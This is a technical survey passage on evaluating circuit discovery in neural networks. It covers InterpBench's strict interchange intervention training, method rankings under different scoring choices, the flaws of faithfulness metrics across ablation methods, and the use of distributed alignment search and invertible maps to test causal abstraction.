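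L_IIT = Σ over b, s of Loss(algorithm's output on b with V from s, network's output on b with Π(V) from s).

If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm correctly predicts what every such swap does to the network.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives p and q, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. The intended algorithm stores p in h₁ and q in h₂ and then combines them. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1, the source input is p = 1, q = 0, and h₁ in the base run is replaced with its value from the source run. The algorithm outputs "true" because it now has p = 1 and q = 1, but the network outputs "false" because its sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The network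 and the algorithm agree on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25%. A single training update raised this to 100% and left the answers on ordinary inputs unchanged.

### Work done outside the circuit

IIT swaps only neurons that stand for some variable. The network may have many others, and nothing in the loss stops them from affecting the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *INTERPBENCH* with the function f(x) = 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the intended circuit.

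Such a network could, for instance, add A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, where A is the intended circuit. The output is right for every x because B and C cancel. With base input 1 and source input 4, swapping A changes the output from 5 to 14, as the algorithm predicts, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping B changes the output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B also affects the output. A discovery method that correctly reported B would be marked wrong, because the answer key includes only A.

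Gupta and colleagues correct this with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which also swaps components that stand for nothing in the algorithm. For such a component U, the strictness loss is

L_strict = Σ over b, s of Loss(correct answer for b, network's output on b with U from s).

This loss penalises any component outside the circuit if swapping in its value from another input changes the answer. In the example, swapping B gives 8 when the correct answer is 5, so the squared error is 9. SIIT combines this loss with the IIT loss and an ordinary loss on the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

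The strictness loss doesn't penalise a constant. Suppose A = 3x, B = 2 and C = 0. B supplies part of the answer, but swapping it between inputs replaces 2 with 2, so all three losses are zero.

### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. By their count, 85 follow circuits from compiled RASP programs, and one follows a simplified version of the published IOI circuit. They wrote 26 of the programs with GPT-4's help and took 59 from an existing collection. Their main evaluation covers 16 of the program-based models, whose tasks include detecting spam keywords and removing repeated tokens. They trained the other 69 later with a slightly different procedure.

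In each case, the compiled network serves as the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues matched each of its MLPs to the MLP in the same layer of a new transformer, and each of its attention heads to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are not part of the circuit. For IOI, each step of the algorithm corresponds to a whole layer.

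The 16 main models were trained until they scored 100% on two measures on held-out inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps inside the circuit that change the output as the algorithm predicts. Its strict counterpart is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Most of the later models came within half a percentage point of 100% on both.

To check the result, Gupta and colleagues swapped each component one at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. In the models trained with IIT alone, several components outside the circuit had large effects. In the 16 strict models, no outside component changed more than 9% of answers, and most changed none.

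They also compared the strict models with "natural" ones, transformers that learned the same task by ordinary supervised training. For the x-counting task, the KL divergence between the weight distributions (zero if they are identical) was 0.16 for the strict and natural models, and 6.87 for the compiled and natural ones. They then ran a circuit discovery method at a range of thresholds, ablated everything outside the circuit it found, and recorded the accuracy that remained. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the natural model's accuracies was 0.80 for strict models and 0.57 for compiled ones. Models trained with IIT alone were slightly closer to the natural ones on both measures, so the strictness loss may make models a little less realistic. The natural models are tiny networks that perform one task, so resembling them is only a first step towards resembling a language model.

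### What the answer key leaves open

In a strict model, the evaluator knows which heads and MLPs change the answer when their activations are swapped one at a time on inputs like those in training. The evaluator also knows which program variable each one represents.

The known circuit doesn't specify the computation inside each component. A head can influence the output through where it attends, what it copies, or both, and the training doesn't favour any of these. Gupta and colleagues therefore score discovery methods on whole heads, even when a method distinguishes a head's queries, keys and values. The list of components can also fail to show what task the model performs. Squaring every number and cubing every number each take one lookup in one MLP, so a correct circuit wouldn't distinguish the two models.

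Constant contributions occur in practice. Gupta and colleagues changed one component at a time and found that components outside the circuit had almost no effect when set to their average activation, but some had large effects when set to zero (zero ablation). In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of answers. We'd expect this from components like B = 2. Gupta and colleagues say it may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable because it can put a network into states it never normally reaches.

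Swapping one component at a time can also miss components that back each other up. When all the components outside the circuit were set to their averages together, leaving the circuit to work alone, only seven of the 16 models kept an accuracy of at least 90%. The x-counting model's accuracy fell to zero, counting answers within 0.05 of the correct value as right. Gupta and colleagues point out that 84% of its answers were within 0.25 and 99% within 0.5. But the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a model that always output 0.5 would be within 0.5 every time. Gupta and colleagues suspect that ablating so much at once disrupts the activations, as it does in ordinary models. For the later 69 models, they swapped random sets of outside components together during training to discourage backups.

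The answer key can also include unnecessary components. In the model trained to return its input unchanged, swapping one of the circuit's components had no measurable effect on the answer. A discovery method that left this component out would score lower, even though leaving it out seems correct. On inputs unlike the training data, neither training loss constrains the model, and components outside the circuit may become active.

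### Ranking the discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing (SP) learns a mask over the components, and its edge version learns one over the connections, with a penalty in both for keeping too many. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, for all connections at once. A variant, EAP-IG, improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several intermediate points. The study scored each method by AUROC, with the circuit's connections as the positive examples.

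| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that a random ACDC score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and node SP. With known circuits, the difference is clear. Plain EAP did worst, while EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models doesn't establish that. ACDC's advantage over edge SP is significant but small, and edge SP was also statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG.

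EAP's poor result may partly reflect how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until both accuracies reached 100%. This puts gradient-based methods such as EAP at a disadvantage that they might not have on other models.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how the scores are calculated. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran the five methods on 15 InterpBench models and one new one. When AUROC was calculated from circuits of ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median. When every available threshold was used, the medians were 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP-IG, 0.960 for EAP, 0.855 for edge SP and 0.848 for node SP. EAP, which had been last, was now well ahead of both versions of SP. This second calculation isn't quite a fair comparison, because ACDC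 and SP contribute at most 16 settings each, while the EAP methods contribute a point for every distinct score.

A method can also have a high AUROC without finding the circuit. Suppose a network has 110 connections, 6 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks six wrong connections first and the six right ones next. Its AUROC is 98/104 = 0.94, yet a circuit made of its six top-ranked connections would contain none of the right ones. Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each method to circuits no larger than the true one. ACDC's median precision was then 0.71 and its median recall 0.56, so it typically missed over 40% of the circuit.

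### Later work on InterpBench

Tan and colleagues needed many different circuits to train a graph neural network to predict some known circuits from others. They count 84 program-based models in the released collection and two for IOI. One of the 84 was defective, and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others at the level where InterpBench scores them. A score averaged over the whole collection therefore covers far fewer distinct circuits than models. Making more models is hard. Of 30 new programs they put through strict training, 21 produced models that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and they kept eight.

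*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the 16 main cases and IOI to test a method that fits a sparse linear regression to recorded activations and makes no interventions. The method recovered circuits about as accurately as EAP-IG with a fraction of the compute.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the 84 program-based models to test how well AI agents explain circuits. They labelled each of 163 components with one of five roles and a short description, both taken from the RASP programs. An agent receives the circuit and has to work out what each component does. This largely prevents agents from relying on remembered published answers, since hardly anyone has written about these circuits.

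With four language models, the agent chose the right role for 67% to 79% of components. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the agent's descriptions, including those they had written themselves. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades, and the averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. An agent might come close to the lowest role accuracy without running any experiments. The circuits contain 120 MLPs and 43 attention heads, and the role counts suggest that three of the roles belong only to MLPs and two only to heads. If so, always choosing the most common role for the component's type would be right for 72 MLPs and 32 heads, or 64% of components. The circuits are also short, averaging 1.94 components, so they are a limited test of whether an agent can explain how components work together.

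### From small models to large ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find circuits here won't find them in leading language models. That is plausible for a method that fails because it can't follow a simple computation. It is less convincing for EAP, which may have failed because the gradients were unusually small. A ranking of methods also carries over only if they keep their order in larger, messier networks.

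There are reasons to doubt that they will. In InterpBench's IOI model, swapping the median component of the circuit changed 99% of answers, and no component outside it changed more than 0.1%. When Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2 Small, using the published IOI circuit, the median was 1.4% for heads in the circuit and 0.8% for the rest, and some heads outside it had larger effects than some inside. A method that easily separates 99% from 0.1% may not separate 1.4% from 0.8%, and methods may rank differently on the two models.

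The small models may also allow shortcuts. Many of the components outside the circuit that mattered under zero ablation had activations that hardly varied between inputs. If this is common, a method could do well by picking the components whose activations vary. This shortcut would not work in a language model that performs thousands of tasks, because nearly every component's activations vary, whether or not it contributes to the task under study.

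Nobody can yet check a ranking directly on a large model because, as Tan and colleagues note, there is no established way to obtain a unique, correct circuit for one. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) argue from experiments on a 416-million-parameter transformer that preserving behaviour doesn't single out one circuit, and even on InterpBench, scores based on behaviour can favour the wrong circuit.

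Khan and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence from running their agent on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Claude's descriptions had also scored higher on the small models, by 0.58 to 0.46. But this test covered only one circuit and two language models, and the agent was given the circuit to explain rather than having to find it.

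For now, if one method consistently beats another by a large margin on InterpBench, as ACDC beats node SP, that is a reason to try it first on a larger model. The order of methods with similar scores is much weaker guidance because it can change with how the score is calculated. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each model on many tasks and specifying circuits in terms of subspaces rather than whole heads. Such models could contain superposition, and their known circuits would be specified in more detail, but researchers would still need much larger ones to test whether the rankings hold.

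## Faithfulness scores and the wrong circuits they accept

Ordinary language models don't come with known circuits, as InterpBench's models do, so researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's. Discovery methods such as ACDC use such scores to decide which connections to keep, so a flaw in the score can distort both the search and the final evaluation.

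One common version compares probabilities. Let p_M be the probabilities that the model M assigns to possible next tokens after a prompt x, and let p_S,a be the probabilities when only the circuit S is left intact and ablation method a replaces the rest. The score is

F_a(S) = −(average over prompts x of D_KL(p_M ‖ p_S,a)), where D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Identical probabilities have a KL divergence of zero, so the best possible score is 0.

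There are three main ways to replace the activations outside the circuit. For example, the model should complete the prompt "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to" with "Tom".

- Resample ablation copies in activations from another prompt, the donor, which might have three different names in the same sentence. This removes information about who is who, but keeps whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next.
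- Mean ablation uses each activation's average over many such prompts, which also preserves what they have in common.
- Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, so the circuit has to work out for itself that a name comes next.

### Why size has to be fixed

The whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit, scoring 0 under all three methods because nothing lies outside it to ablate, but it explains nothing. A faithfulness score is therefore informative only when we know the circuit's size and compare its score with those of other circuits of the same size.

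The simplest comparison is with random sets of connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outranked all 100 random sets of the same size. This test is easy to pass because a small random set is unlikely to contain an unbroken path from the relevant words to the output. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a harder test, comparing each task's circuit with circuits for other tasks. They found circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks and zeroed each one in turn. With circuits found by EAP-IG, the gradient-based method from the previous section, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Such a circuit can beat random sets even if it consists mostly of parts that the model uses across tasks.

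### How MIB scores circuits of many sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, avoid choosing a single size. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Their m is a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It compares the right answer with the answer that would be right for the donor prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

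f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one gets 0, and one that matches the model gets 1. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds when allowed a share k of the connections, the two benchmark scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards components that help with the task and has no upper limit. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on one model. Those circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) penalises overshooting as well as falling short, so it is the better guide to whether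 a circuit behaves like the model.

CMD depends mostly on large circuits, because sizes from 10% to 100% of the model's connections make up 90% of the range of k. A method whose circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 5% and match the model perfectly from 10% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.07, close to the best possible score of 0. If its circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model, its CMD would be 0.75, which is what Mueller and colleagues measured for random circuits in GPT-2 Small.

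Only one part of the circuit benchmark uses a known circuit. For that part, Mueller and colleagues trained an InterpBench-style model to do IOI, the task in the Anna and Tom example, and used AUROC to score how well each method identified the circuit's connections. The results for GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama are based only on behaviour.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 |
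|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of replacing each connection in turn, has the best CMD on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for components whose outputs resemble later components' inputs and makes no interventions, ties with one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but has a far worse CMD. The CMDs and the known-circuit scores come from different models, and exact patching ran on fewer examples because it is slow, so these results don't show that its GPT-2 circuits are wrong. But they give little reason to treat a good CMD as evidence that a method has found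 the right connections. Arad and colleagues list five newer methods whose CMDs match or beat those of earlier methods in most cases, but none has a score on the known circuit.

### The ablation changes the answer

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, to a median well above 100% in one set-up. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every word position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

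The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

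Miller and colleagues also found that the choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. Their example is the compiled network from the previous section that computes the fraction of tokens that are x. One of its connections carries only token positions to an attention head. Positions are the same in every input of the same length, so resampling this connection changes nothing, and the correct circuit under resampling excludes it. Zeroing the connection destroys the position information, so the correct circuit under zero ablation includes it. An earlier evaluation had used the zero-ablation circuit as its answer key for methods that searched by resampling, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead and had all three methods search over connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

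Researchers can respond by reporting several scores. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides six checks for this reason. But someone choosing between two circuits still has to decide which score to follow.

### When the less accurate circuit scores higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits of equal size correctly. They used 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four with published circuits: IOI, greater-than, acronyms, and docstring. In the docstring task, a small transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

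They made candidates without a discovery method by editing these reference circuits. Each edit replaced some of the circuit's parts, chosen at random, with the same number from outside it. The edits replaced anywhere from a single part to 75% of the circuit, usually with 30 random versions at each level.

They measured each candidate's faithfulness on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured its agreement with the model:

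Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit's top choice, under resample ablation, is the model's top choice.

They averaged this over three donors per prompt. Q always uses resampling, whichever ablation the faithfulness score uses. A score misranks two circuits, B for better and W for worse, if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B).

Suppose that on some prompt the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Circuit W gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergences are

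W: 0.60 ln(0.60/0.49) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.51) ≈ 0.02,

B: 0.60 ln(0.60/0.95) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.05) ≈ 0.56.

So W scores better on faithfulness, although only B gives the model's answer. If this pattern held across the prompts, Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked.

The table gives their results for pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks with published circuits. Each cell has the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in those pairs.

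| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

For greater-than, choosing by zero-ablation faithfulness was slightly worse than tossing a coin.

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared each method's circuits with one another. On the tasks with published circuits, resampling faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs from edge subnetwork probing, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. In these pairs, a researcher who kept the circuit rated more faithful would have discarded the one that agreed with the model more often.

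### How much the reversals prove

In the worked example, B isn't obviously the better explanation. W's probabilities are within 0.11 of the model's, and it gives the other answer only because the model's probabilities were nearly even. B gives the right answer with far too much confidence. The two measures capture different kinds of resemblance, and neither tests whether the mechanism is the same. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern only behaviour.

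The largest numbers in the table also compare different ablations. Zero-ablation F measures how a circuit behaves when the rest of the network is set to zero, while Q measures how it behaves when the rest takes its activations from another prompt. As in the x-counting network, these two conditions can require different circuits. If Q had used zero ablation, resampling faithfulness would probably have been the score with many misrankings. For greater-than, Q counts any end year later than the start year as correct, so the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% reflects how well circuits perform the task, not how well they reproduce the model's answers.

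The first problem doesn't affect the resampling results, because F and Q then use the same ablation. But most of the misrankings under resampling are small. Among the discovered circuits for the four published tasks, the median loss was 0.67 points. With 100 prompts and three donors, that is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. F and Q also come from different prompts, so chance alone could reverse the ranking of some pairs this close. Losses of at least five points occurred in 36 of 5,316 pairs, or 0.7%, and the share was about the same for edited circuits.

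The problem extends beyond KL divergence. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by how strongly they favoured the correct answers, in logits and in probabilities. Across the three ablations, the wrong circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits for these tasks. In 144 of those cases, the loss was at least five points.

### Restoring the missing signals

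Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run during the test, but some of their inputs come from a donor, an average or zeros. A circuit might score well because it works on these unusual inputs rather than because it does what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered or reference circuits, half of them misranked under resampling. Each pair had a loss of at least 0.5 points and was misranked on both sets of prompts, which excludes many chance reversals. They then restored some of the connections outside the circuits to their values from a normal run of the model on the same prompt, and recalculated faithfulness. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, and counted a set as successful only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

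This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The median successful set at that level contained 17 connections, all leading into one component.

The replaced inputs affect the ranking, but the experiment doesn't show that they usually make it less accurate. With so many attempts per pair, the same search might also reverse many correct rankings, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. The largest restorations are also hard to interpret because they put back about 80% of the groups. This brings both circuits close to the whole model, and any circuit that close is nearly faithful.

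### Circuits that don't make the model's mistakes

High agreement with the model can be misleading when the model is nearly always right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

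The published IOI circuit comes close to this. Under mean ablation its faithfulness was 0.956, where 1 matches the model, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Three circuits found automatically reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7%, although all four agreed with the model on at least 97.3% of the prompts it got right. The gap remained for every IOI circuit when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers for which the model's top choices were equally close. This comparison matters because the top choices are often close when a model makes a mistake, so small differences could easily change those answers.

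They then searched for what the published circuit was missing. Adding 63 attention outputs, each from a particular head at a particular word position, raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3%. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this with information from a prompt about a snack, the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had reproduced because of the additions. The original circuit had scored high on faithfulness despite leaving out a part of the computation that sometimes decides the answer.

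### What the known circuits add

The ten InterpBench tasks can be used to check Q itself, because their reference circuits are known to be right. The references agreed with their models on 97.3% to 100% of answers, and agreement generally fell as edits removed more of the circuit. On one task, it fell from 99.9% to 58.3% when a fifth of the connections changed, and to 3.1% when three quarters did. On another, replacing three quarters of the connections only lowered agreement from 97.3% to 90.2%, so a circuit can lose most of the right connections and still usually give the model's answer.

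Q also can't identify the true circuit among good candidates. EAP-IG's circuits matched or exceeded the known mechanism's average agreement on all ten tasks. One reason may be that the reference circuits for these mechanisms contain unnecessary connections. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit, and Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from those components to preserve the circuit's behaviour. For one task, this turned 30 listed connections into 587. Replacing some of these connections with others wouldn't necessarily make a circuit a less accurate explanation.

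The comparisons between references and edited circuits are more informative. Under resampling, faithfulness and Q disagreed in 50 of 1,769 such pairs, and none of the 50 involved a loss of five points or more. In some of the 50, faithfulness may have been correct to rank the known circuit first, because Q alone decides which circuit counts as better.

Under zero ablation they disagreed in 539 pairs, and in 364 of these the loss was at least five points. Every known circuit scored at least 97.3% on Q, so no edited circuit could beat it by five points. Faithfulness must therefore have ranked the edited circuit above the known one in those 364 pairs, about a fifth of the total. Choosing by zero-ablation faithfulness would have meant picking the damaged copy in each of them.

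That is strong evidence against using zero ablation to choose circuits in these models, but it might be expected, because components outside an InterpBench circuit may supply constants (see the previous section). Zeroing these can break the known circuit, while an edited circuit may happen to keep some of them. The answer key is correct for resampling, and with that ablation there are no large failures of the known circuits against the references.

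Faithfulness under resampling still can't establish that a circuit is the model's mechanism, because two circuits with little overlap may both be faithful. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this strong circuit non-uniqueness. A more direct test of the score would remove unnecessary connections from the InterpBench references, then compare the score with the number of true connections each candidate keeps.

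## Matching a network to an algorithm

Faithfulness scores test whether a set of components can produce the model's output, but not what each component computes. To test that, researchers can swap activations between two inputs, using the interchange interventions described in the section on known circuits. If every swap has the effect that an algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. InterpBench trained its networks to pass this test. For an ordinary network, researchers have to find activations whose swaps have the predicted effects.

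### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with the same two-step algorithm as the earlier p and q example. The first step sets V₁ = p and V₂ = q, and the second outputs "true" if both are true. This time the network's two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

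It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs.

An alignment map specifies which activations hold each variable. The obvious choice here is h₁ for V₁ and h₂ for V₂. To test this, let the base input be p = 0, q = 1 and the source input be p = 1, q = 1, and swap V₁:

1. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true, as in the source, and V₂ is still true, as in the base. The output is "true".
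2. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60, as in the source, and h₂ is still 0.94, as in the base. The sum is 1.54, so the output is "false".

This swap counts against the alignment. The formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Gupta and colleagues used to check InterpBench, is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ over b, s of 1[network's output on b with V's activations from s = algorithm's output on b with V from s],

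where n is the number of inputs and 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. In this example, 15 of the 16 swaps agree for each variable, so the IIA is 93.75%. For larger networks, researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs.

The network does follow the algorithm, but neither neuron holds exactly one variable. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates them:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

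Apart from rounding, y₁ is p and y₂ is q. If we repeat the swap with y₁, the pair (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With this alignment, all 32 swaps agree.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable. For each base and source, DAS computes

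h′ = R⁻¹(R·h_b with its first k entries replaced by those of R·h_s),

runs the rest of the network from h′, and adjusts the rotation R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

They tried this on a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z). Both A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D count as true. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for this algorithm, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the last step, never scored above 55%, compared with about 50% for chance. These scores come from the same data that DAS used to learn the rotations, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

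A second experiment shows that a perfect IIA can still be misleading. The network was a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation inside the subspace for this variable, and found that they could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace apparently held the two words, and the network had yet to compute the relation between them. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of about 50%, which suggests that this network had computed the relation.

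### The theorem

Causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function φ of a layer's activations. They proved that if a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some φ gives a perfect match between them, whatever the algorithm's intermediate steps. The theorem has five assumptions:

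1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

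The second assumption almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding in its arithmetic. The third can fail because some models can't output certain tokens, whatever their activations are, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, so are the activations they can produce. Sutter and colleagues give each of these activations a code in which every coordinate is unique to that activation. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of any variable in the algorithm. When nobody intervenes, φ⁻¹ converts the code back to the original activation, and the network gives its usual, correct answer.

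A swap mixes coordinates from two codes. Suppose that in the p and q example the base has the code (3, 3) and the source has (4, 4). Swapping V₁ gives (4, 3), which no input produces, so the proof can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The algorithm outputs "true" after this swap, so the proof chooses an activation from which the network also outputs "true". By the third assumption, there are uncountably many such activations, so each mixed code can have its own and φ stays invertible.

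The map therefore works like a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer, so a perfect match is no evidence about the steps the network uses. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

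### Perfect scores on untrained models

Their experiments show that people can learn maps nearly this permissive. They compared maps based on single neurons, rotations, and small non-linear invertible networks of varying size. On the equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest that the third layer no longer represents the two equalities as separate variables. With the non-linear networks, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so a conclusion about where a network stores a variable can depend on the kind of map used.

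Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for frozen networks with random weights, which can't do the equality task. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer. But for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even in trained networks. They suspect that their maps were too small, since the activations did seem to contain the object's identity.

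For language models, they used indirect object identification (IOI), the Anna and Tom task from the previous section. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but they could align the algorithm with every model. With random weights, every model reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it, possibly because training had made the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

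| Map for Pythia-410M | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% later in training |
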